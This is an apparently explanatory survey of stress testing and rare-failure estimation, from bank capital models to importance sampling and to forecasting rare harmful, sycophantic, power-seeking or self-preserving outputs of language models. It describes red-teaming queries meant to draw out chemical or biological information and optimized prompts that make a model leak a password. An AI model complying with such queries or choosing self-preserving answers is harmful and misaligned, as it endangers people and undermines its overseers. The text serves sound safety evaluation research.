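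The Basel Committee's 2016 standards for trading risk replaced 99% value-at-risk with 97.5% expected shortfall in banks' own capital models. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom they are 2.65 and 2.82, so the new measure requires more capital when tails are heavy. But the backtests still count how often losses exceed value-at-risk, partly because expected shortfall can't be scored on its own.

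In 2009 the Basel Committee reported that the stress scenarios banks had used before the financial crisis tended to assume mild, short shocks and to underestimate how far losses in different markets would coincide. Even scenarios that banks called severe typically produced estimated losses of no more than three months' earnings.

Supervisors then began setting common scenarios for large banks, but these could be too mild as well. The "more adverse" scenario in the US test of early 2009 assumed average unemployment of 8.9% that year, but the actual figure was 9.3%.

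### When extremes coincide

If two events each have a 1% chance of occurring, they coincide once in 10,000 cases when they are independent and once in 100 when they always occur together. A stress test that treats them as independent can therefore understate the joint risk by a factor of 100.

The correlation between two losses doesn't determine how often both are extreme at once. If two losses are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, then when one passes its 1-in-100 level, the other also does in 13% of cases. At the 1-in-1,000 level, the figure falls to 5%. If the losses instead follow a joint Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the figures are 29% and 26%. The two losses would then pass their 1-in-1,000 levels together about once in 3,800 cases, compared with once in 18,000 for normal losses.

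Since historical data contain few joint extremes, researchers have tried to generate artificial ones. Gupta and Deo ask what a generator must preserve for the resulting scenarios to be valid. They treat the risk factors as a vector, with a length R that measures the overall severity of a shock and a direction that describes which factors are large together. For a broad class of heavy-tailed risks, the lengths above a high threshold t approximately follow a power law,

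P(R > r | R > t) ≈ (t/r)^s

where s sets how quickly the tail falls off. In the limit, the direction no longer depends on the length. Gupta and Deo prove that a generator gets the probabilities of all joint losses in a wide class right in this limit only if it preserves the whole joint tail, including the directions. Otherwise, at least one of those probabilities will be wrong.

A tester who checks risks only singly and in pairs can miss differences in how three risks combine to produce an extreme loss. Gupta and Deo construct two systems of three risks in which every risk has the same tail and every pair is equally likely to pass a common high threshold together. When the total loss is extreme, the chance that each risk contributes more than a quarter of it is 5.3% in one system and 7.2% in the other.

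Their generator learns the directions from moderately extreme cases, then gives each generated direction a length drawn from the fitted power law. In one test, they simulated 20 insurers exposed to ten risks. The generator had 1,000 observations and learned directions from the 100 largest. The researchers then estimated each insurer's losses in an event that had a 0.5% probability and put all 20 under stress at once. The median error for the worst-estimated insurer was about 15%, compared with 25% when they used only the observed joint extremes and 47% for a standard Student t model. They chose to simulate risks that satisfied their method's assumptions but that the Student t model couldn't represent, so their method's advantage may be smaller on real data.

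Estimates also become less accurate for more extreme outcomes. In a related experiment, *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) used the same approach to estimate the expected shortfall of a simulated portfolio. The median estimate was 3.2% too high for the worst 5% of outcomes and 17.1% too high for the worst 0.1%. For the worst 0.1%, the true value was 18.7, and 95% of the estimates fell between 12.8 and 37.3. This range excludes variation from retraining, because Gupta and Deo trained the generator only once. They warn that the method may fail if different mechanisms dominate at different levels of severity.

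Reverse stress testing requires a more accurate generator, because its result depends on the probability density at individual points. A generator can estimate the probabilities of joint losses correctly and still identify the wrong cause. In Gupta and Deo's test with five risks, their generator came closer than the Student t model to the true most likely cause of a joint failure. For a failure with a 2% probability, its average squared error was 0.059, compared with 0.193 for the Student t model. For a failure with a 1% probability, the gap was smaller, at 0.066 compared with 0.095.

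### Equal benchmark scores, different stress results

Stress tests can distinguish between models that score equally well on ordinary benchmarks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently under other conditions, and the ordinary test doesn't show which of them the process has produced.

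The researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. A stress test using brightened photographs separated the versions less clearly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

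D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type that was not. A hospital that checked calibration only on the familiar cameras could not have known which version to trust with a new one.

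Stress tests that compare subgroups need enough cases in each one. When researchers split the results of ten versions of a skin-condition classifier by skin type, accuracy seemed to vary more between versions for two of the types. Sampling noise could easily explain the variation for one (p = 0.29, 437 cases). The evidence for the other was stronger but still weak (p = 0.03, 798 cases), particularly because the researchers had tested four types.

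D'Amour and colleagues also tested how changing a single detail of an input affected the output. They trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed closely with human ratings. They then measured whether each version rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a woman or about a man. The correlation between this preference and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Averaging the versions would have hidden how strongly some relied on gender.

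Later work supports the finding but limits how far it extends. The 100 versions of a wind-forecasting network that Wessel and colleagues trained also had nearly equal average scores but very different calibration in the tail. But Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data, although the relationship was weaker for some shifts. A large difference in benchmark accuracy may therefore help predict which of two models is more robust, while a difference of a tenth of a point between two versions of the same model is almost useless for this.

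A stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to run the test again. Developers can also use stress tests to choose among several versions, but they then need new scenarios to evaluate the chosen version, because its score on the old ones will be partly luck.

### Building scenarios for time-series models

Zhao and colleagues argue that developers of time-series models should test mainly on constructed scenarios. Existing robustness tests mostly add random noise, delete random values or search for small changes that cause large errors. Real failures have more structure. A heatwave builds up and fades, a sensor fault can accompany a surge in demand, and one broken power line can overload the next.

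One proposed method starts with a real or simulated series X and applies an explicit operation φ to it, giving a stressed series φ(X; Θ). The parameters Θ describe the disturbance in terms an engineer would recognize, such as its size, its duration or the share of sensors that fail. Testers would report the error for each setting of Θ instead of a single average. The scenarios should cover temporary events and lasting changes, in one variable and in several, each at graded levels of severity.

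Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. They argue that larger training sets would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model can memorize every past crisis without learning to handle a new one. They respond to the objection that invented scenarios are less realistic than historical ones by arguing that a scenario should be judged by whether it keeps the structure of a real failure, and that there are too few historical examples of each kind. They accept that developers might tune models to published scenarios, but suggest keeping some combinations of parameters secret.

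The second reply is only partly convincing. If the scenario disables some sensors, the correct forecast doesn't change, because the weather and the demand for electricity are the same. If it adds a surge in demand, the tester has to work out what would have happened next, usually with a simulator, and any error in the simulator becomes an error in the answers used to score the model. The proposal also offers no experimental evidence yet that models that do well on constructed scenarios will do better in the next real crisis.

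### Whether chosen scenarios can give a failure rate

Failing in 30 of 100 chosen scenarios doesn't mean that a system will fail 30% of the time in use, because the designer's mix of scenarios doesn't match how often they occur. Zhao and colleagues' framework doesn't solve this problem, since it gives the error for each setting of Θ but not how often each setting occurs.

Developers can make some decisions without knowing how often a model will fail. If it fails under conditions that could plausibly occur, they have found a fault they can investigate, however rare those conditions are. Bank supervisors likewise test whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a given recession without asking how likely that recession is.

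When a decision does need a rate, the tester can combine stress tests with separate evidence on how often each scenario occurs. If the scenarios don't overlap, the overall chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(k) × P(failure | k) + P(other) × P(failure | other)

where k runs over the scenarios and "other" means any case outside them. Stress tests can estimate P(failure | k), and weather records or operating logs may supply P(k).

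Testing a rare scenario directly can take far fewer trials than sampling at random from ordinary use. Suppose a scenario occurs once in 10,000 uses, and the developer wants to show that it causes less than one failure per million uses. The failure rate within the scenario must then be below 1%. By the rule of three, about 300 trials of the scenario without a failure would be enough, compared with three million random trials.

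The 300 trials have to represent the scenario as it occurs in practice. Picking only its most severe versions will probably make the estimated failure rate too high, and picking mild ones will make it too low. Importance sampling can correct for such choices, but only if the tester knows how much more often each case appears in the test than in ordinary use. An error in P(k) also changes the estimate proportionally, so a scenario that is five times as common as the developer thought will cause five times as many failures as estimated.

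Cases outside every scenario are harder to deal with. If they make up one in 10,000 uses and nobody has tested them, they alone could cause up to 100 failures per million uses, even if the system passed every stress test.

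## Estimating rare failures by directed sampling

When test conditions come from a random process that the tester can inspect, such as a traffic simulator or a language model generating its next word, the tester can know the exact probability of each condition. The tester can then steer the process towards failure and correct the estimated failure rate for the steering.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x in ordinary use, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester samples from a different distribution q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x):

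estimate = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated runs, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that can happen in ordinary use.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 failures, and so about a million ordinary samples. Now suppose we sample from a proposal distribution that makes every failure 1,000 times as likely, so that the system fails a tenth of the time. In 900 samples we will see about 90 failures, and we give each a weight of 0.001 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated failure rate is then 90 × 0.001/900, or 0.0001, again with a standard error of 10% of its value.

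Much of this saving disappears if the proposal favours some failures over others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and D measures how far its mix of failures differs from the mix in ordinary use. If kind k makes up a share aₖ of failures in ordinary use and bₖ under the proposal, and weights are equal within each kind, then D = Σ aₖ²/bₖ − 1. In the example above, D is zero. If two kinds of failure are equally common in ordinary use but 90% of the proposal's failures are of one kind, D is about 1.8, and the required sample rises from 900 to about 2,700.

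### Reaching a failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* avoids the need for a proposal by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester chooses a score s that measures how close a run came to failure, and a rising series of thresholds L₁ to L_K, the last of which is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

In a driving simulator, the thresholds might be gaps between two cars of 10 metres, 5 metres, 2 metres and zero. The tester starts many runs, keeps those that reach the first threshold, copies them, and continues each copy with fresh random events. If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next of the four thresholds, the estimated probability of a collision is one in 10,000. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all, provided that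 runs reaching the same threshold have similar chances of reaching the next one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to text. The researchers generate many responses at once from the original model, pausing at intervals to sort the partial responses into bins. They then fill each bin with about the same number of copies of its partial responses, and the copies share the bin's total weight. For example, if one of 100 partial responses is alone in its bin, its weight of 0.01 might be split among 25 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in failure, and Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased however the tester chooses the bins.

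An unbiased estimate can still be useless in practice if most runs find no failures. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. With random bins, 91% of runs found no failure, compared with about 84% expected from plain sampling with the same budget of 14,336 samples. When the bins were based first on the model's internal state and later on a toxicity score, only 3% to 9% of runs found none.

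Even then, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, and the standard deviation of their estimates was larger than the failure probability they were estimating. One version's average over 40 runs came within 1% of the reference value, but this must be partly luck, because the reference value comes from about 13 failures in a million plain samples and so has a standard error of about 28%.

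### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* applies reverse stress testing to a sequence of events. It looks for a likely path to failure instead of estimating a failure rate. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems* (2015). An algorithm controls the random disturbances in a simulator, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely paths to failure.

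An engineer can study the resulting path and fix the fault behind it. But the probability of the most likely path can be far below the overall chance of failure. If one path has a probability of one in 100 million, and 100,000 others each have a probability of one in a billion, the others together cause a failure once in 10,000 runs. The search is therefore better for finding regions that a proposal should cover than for estimating how often the system fails.

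### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Driving was an early application of these methods because road testing takes so many miles. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including learned perception, on a simulated highway. The other cars followed a model of human driving learned from recorded US traffic. The researchers used adaptive importance sampling, which shifts the proposal distribution step by step towards more dangerous traffic. This method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as plain simulation.

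In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger gain, estimating that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. Their simulated drivers usually behave normally, but at critical moments they make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and the weights correct for the difference. The researchers trained these drivers only on moments that affected safety, after removing the uneventful stretches from the data. They then tested the method by driving a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it.

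The two studies' gains aren't directly comparable, because the number of plain samples needed grows in proportion to the event's rarity. A method tested on rarer crashes can show a larger gain without being better.

Both studies estimate the crash rate in the modelled traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. Sampling more runs reduces the random error but leaves any error in the traffic model unchanged. Errors in the modelled probabilities multiply over a sequence of actions. If a crash requires ten unusual actions in a row, and each is 20% more common in reality than in the model, the true probability of that sequence is about six times the estimate. Recorded traffic contains few of the manoeuvres that lead to crashes, so the modelled probabilities are least certain for the manoeuvres that most affect the estimate. The vehicle simulator can also introduce errors.

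Importance sampling lets the tester check, without new runs, how much the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model. If p′ is another plausible model of the same traffic, the tester can reweight the old runs by p′(x)/q(x) and see how much the estimate changes. This works only if the proposal q also covers the crashes that are common under p′.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2025) extended the problem to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular token, a word or part of a word, as its most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds to obtain reference probabilities, and tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference probabilities for the rarest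 tokens are based on about four occurrences each.

They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One of these methods splits each of n activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, making n² artificial cases. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

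In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates using known probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Without the correction, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts of an activation as independent, but the way it prepares the data guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

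Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations, using the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token as the score. This gave less biased estimates, but the errors varied more from token to token. The method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some estimates were far too low because the fitted tails were wrong.

A chatbot can respond differently to the same input because its responses usually involve chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any wording designed to bypass their safeguards. For each request, they first generated a response by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 random responses. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one response that a separate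 judge model rated harmful.

| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed. A safety ranking based on one answer per request can therefore be wrong for a service that handles millions of requests.

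A single harmful response in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, so the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies with harmful requests. The judge's mistakes also accumulate across the 10,000 responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged response even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than this, at least on that model's refusals.

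Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophantic answers and invented facts, with the largest reduction in samples where these were rarest.

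The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 will often not appear in 10,000 samples, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the plain estimate was zero. The remaining plain estimates for responses this rare are about 58% too high on average. Some importance-sampling estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion, and plain sampling could not feasibly check them.

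Rewording a request often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700 for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to another, and predicting the risk from untested requests requires further extrapolation.

Liu and colleagues also ran the same estimator on Llama-3.1-8B, with less success. Its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harmful request. In two of those categories, their version of the proposal produced failures less often than the original model did, so importance sampling was unlikely to help. The failure probabilities in those two categories were also 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to work well.

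### Failures the proposal never visits

The main danger in importance sampling is that the proposal may almost never produce one kind of failure. Suppose again that a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and that half of these failures are kind A and half are kind B. The system fails on a tenth of the samples drawn from the proposal, but only one in 1,000 of those failures is kind B.

In a run of 900 samples, there is a 91% chance that all of the roughly 90 failures are of kind A. These failures have equal weights, and the tester reports a failure rate of one in 20,000 with an apparent standard error of about 10%. That is half the true rate, but the tester cannot tell this from the data. In the remaining runs, a failure of kind B usually appears once, with a weight about 1,000 times as large as the others, and raises the estimate to about six times the true rate. The average over many runs is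 correct, but a tester who does one run will most likely report too low a rate.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If the kind of failure that the proposal misses made up 99% of failures in ordinary use, the estimate would be one hundredth of the true rate.

Testers often check importance sampling by the *effective sample size*, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which falls when a few large weights dominate. In the example, the 90 equal weights give an effective sample size of 90, the maximum. Yang and colleagues stress that this measure can't show that a proposal covers every kind of failure, because it uses only the failures that occurred. In their toy example, the proposal sampled mostly from one side of the failure region. Most batches contained no samples from the other side, so the estimated difference between the two mixes of failures was far too small.

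In story-writing tests, Liu and colleagues used two proposal-based estimators for stories above one toxicity threshold, and both came within 8% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold, which made the event 6.6 times as common, and reused the same samples. The new estimates were 58% and 61% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The binning method samples only from the original model, and its estimates stayed within about 2% when it used the model's internal state. Testers who change their definition of harm therefore need a new proposal, even if they have kept their old samples.

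A partial safeguard is to sample from several proposals at once. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) combine proposals that favour an unusual property, such as hard-to-read text, to different degrees. If a share αₖ of the samples comes from proposal qₖ, the weight becomes

p(x) / Σ αₖqₖ(x)

If one of these proposals is the original distribution and it supplies 10% of the samples, no weight can exceed 10. Failures that the other proposals miss can still be hard to find, since they may appear only a tenth as often as in plain sampling.

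Dorman and colleagues generate samples by repeatedly cutting off a text at a random point, letting the model write a new ending, and deciding whether to keep the change. Each new text shares its opening with the previous one, so the process can have trouble reaching failures that look quite different. Yang and colleagues tested this method on events in which the model produces chosen tokens, and it found none of the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with a rival method they had developed, although they gave Dorman and colleagues' method 38% more computing than their own.

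The most informative check is to test an estimator on events with known probabilities. Yang and colleagues chose events such as a given token v appearing anywhere in a response of L tokens. For an ordinary response y, they added up the model's stated probability of v at each step until v first appeared:

Σ P(v | y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1}) × 1{v has not yet appeared}, for ℓ from 1 to L

The average of this sum over many responses is the probability of the event. Every response contributes to the average, even if v never appears in it, so the references are precise to about 1% for events as rare as one in a billion. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion responses to estimate the probability to within 10%.

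Yang and colleagues tested their estimator on GPT-2 Small, using 50-token responses and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. It needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The gain was about 950-fold when the work of building the proposal is included.

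The gains were smaller for events that could happen in more varied ways. For three tokens in a fixed order, the estimator needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but for three tokens in any order, the largest gain was 196-fold. After including the computation used for the proposal, the largest gains fell to 35-fold and 11-fold. For the most common three-token event, which had a probability of 0.7%, the whole procedure took about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

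These tests show that directed sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion when the event is simple enough to verify. A harmful answer can take many more forms than a token appearing, and no comparable formula gives its true probability. Testers can therefore run plain samples alongside the directed ones. By the rule of three, 60,000 plain samples without a failure would rule out a rate above about one in 20,000, even if the proposal missed many failures. Below that rate, the estimate still depends on how well the proposal covers the possible failures.

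### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

When the true probability is known, squared relative error, (estimate/truth − 1)², is a poor way to score estimators if the tester wants to avoid false reassurance. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of 1, which counts as better than the error of 4 for an estimator that returns three times the true probability.

The average of this score can also be unreliable. In the example with failures of kinds A and B, runs that miss kind B have a squared relative error of about 0.25. The average over all possible runs is about 2.8, mostly because of the few that include kind B. If a researcher repeats the estimate ten times, there is a 41% chance that every run misses kind B, in which case the estimator will look much more accurate than it is.

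Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in factors of ten, as |log₁₀(estimate/truth)|, and report the error that 95% of runs stay within. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have an error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. The 95% figure is more stable with few runs, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst 5%.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores that lets the tester decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the penalty is

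∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

A small positive ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 0, the penalty is half the squared error. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, the penalty is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. When α is 2, the penalty becomes ln(e/p) + p/e − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by p^(α−2) before averaging over events of different rarity, so that the same relative error counts about equally for each event.

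The choice of α changed which method won on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. With α at 1.5, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, which protected it from the larger penalties.

Unlike the squared error of the logarithm, all the scores in this family are proper. This matters when a tester is unsure of the probability of failure. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. Under any of Parulekar and Liu's scores, the best estimate is the average, about one in 20,000, which also gives the expected number of failures. Under the squared error of the logarithm, the best estimate is one in a million, 50 times lower. That error is useful for checking whether a method gets the order of magnitude right, but using it to choose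 estimators can favour those that understate the expected number of failures.

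## Forecasting the worst failure in deployment from a small test

Directed sampling works when the tester can inspect the process that generates the test conditions, but nobody can inspect how millions of users decide what to ask a chatbot. A developer has at most a sample of their queries. If one query in 100,000 is very likely to produce a harmful response, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include no such query, but a deployment that receives a million queries will get about ten.

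*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast how dangerous the worst query in deployment will be, even from a test that produced no failures. The method measures how close each test query came to producing a failure, then uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the closest ones.

### From ten queries to a forecast

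The first step is to estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 99 times in 100 and complies once, p is 1%, and a tester who sampled a single response would probably miss the behaviour.

The second step turns each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on a line drawn through the scores converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

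The third step is to fit a line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest-scoring query is roughly a one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth highest is roughly a one-in-100 query. The last step is to extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

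If the one-in-100 query has a probability of 1.1% and the one-in-1,000 query 3.6%, the score rises by 0.305 each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Query | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
| One in 1,000 | −1.20 | 3.6% |
| One in 10,000 | −0.90 | 8.6% |
| One in 100,000 | −0.59 | 16% |

Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, with the shape parameter ξ at zero, though extreme value theory allows other shapes. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of compute. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy is loose, and the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts did.

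### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 19 requests for harmful chemical or biological information. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw the information out. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of drawing out the information with any single query among another 10,000 to 90,000. The test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the experiment isolates the effect of scale.

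Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and that 34% were too low. They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which uses all the test queries instead of only the ten most dangerous. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and usually by a wider margin. Underestimates are the more harmful error because they falsely reassure developers.

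The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's error by less than 0.1.

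Forecasts can easily be far off when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a probability of one in 10 billion and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 100 million. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query is then about eight in a million. If the second probability were ten times higher, the forecast would be about 50 times higher.

Some of the error would remain even if the line were exactly right, because the worst query varies by chance from one deployment to another. In the table's example, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability between about 12% and 33% in 95% of deployments.

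To save computing, the main experiment measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which ignored responses that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average.

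They also forecast which system prompts (a developer's instructions to a model, given before users write to it) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no test prompt had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of what a model would do when given a real task.

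The same line can forecast the chance that at least one response in a deployment will show the behaviour. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce it. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response will produce about ten such responses. Forecasts of this chance from tests of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

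### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For tails that are close to straight, the error, counted as positive when the forecast is too high, is approximately

error = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise arises because a tester doesn't know how rare the highest-scoring test queries are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as belonging to a one-in-1,000 query, but in 95% of tests that query's true rarity is between one in 270 and one in 40,000. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, the noise makes forecasts too high on average. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, the average forecast would suit a deployment about 2.7 times as large. Testers can remove this bias by assigning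 slightly different rarities to the scores, but the random variation remains.

Curvature is the forecast error that arises when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the forecast line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Curvature depends on the model, unlike the distribution of the noise.

The third term applies when deployment includes a dangerous kind of input that the test happens to lack. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it is absent from a test of M inputs but present among N deployment inputs is

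(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a kind of input occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly include it. When the test misses it, the line fitted to the ten test points describes only the common kinds of input, and the forecast can be far too low. Fitting a better curve to the same points wouldn't help if the scores on common inputs carry no information about the scores on the rare kind.

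The noise may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were instead too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

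The eleven results are not independent, since the models come from only two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and were scored on prompts from one dataset. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm. Still, the third term would lead us to expect the contrast with the earlier study. For each request, Jones and colleagues' queries all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they probably varied less than real users' prompts.

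### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Because curvature and the scores on rare inputs depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far it is from the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

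A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore lets a score influence training only in the direction that lowers the score.

They tested this on a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret. One kind of optimized attack made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training the model just to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less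 than six.

Both kinds of training also cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast of such a small risk has little practical use. Much of the gain may have come from squeezing the scores closer together, which shrinks every error, rather than from straightening the tail. When the researchers stretched the trained model's scores back to roughly their original spread in a later version of the game, the squared error was about five times as large as before any training. They caution that there is no single correct way to make this adjustment.

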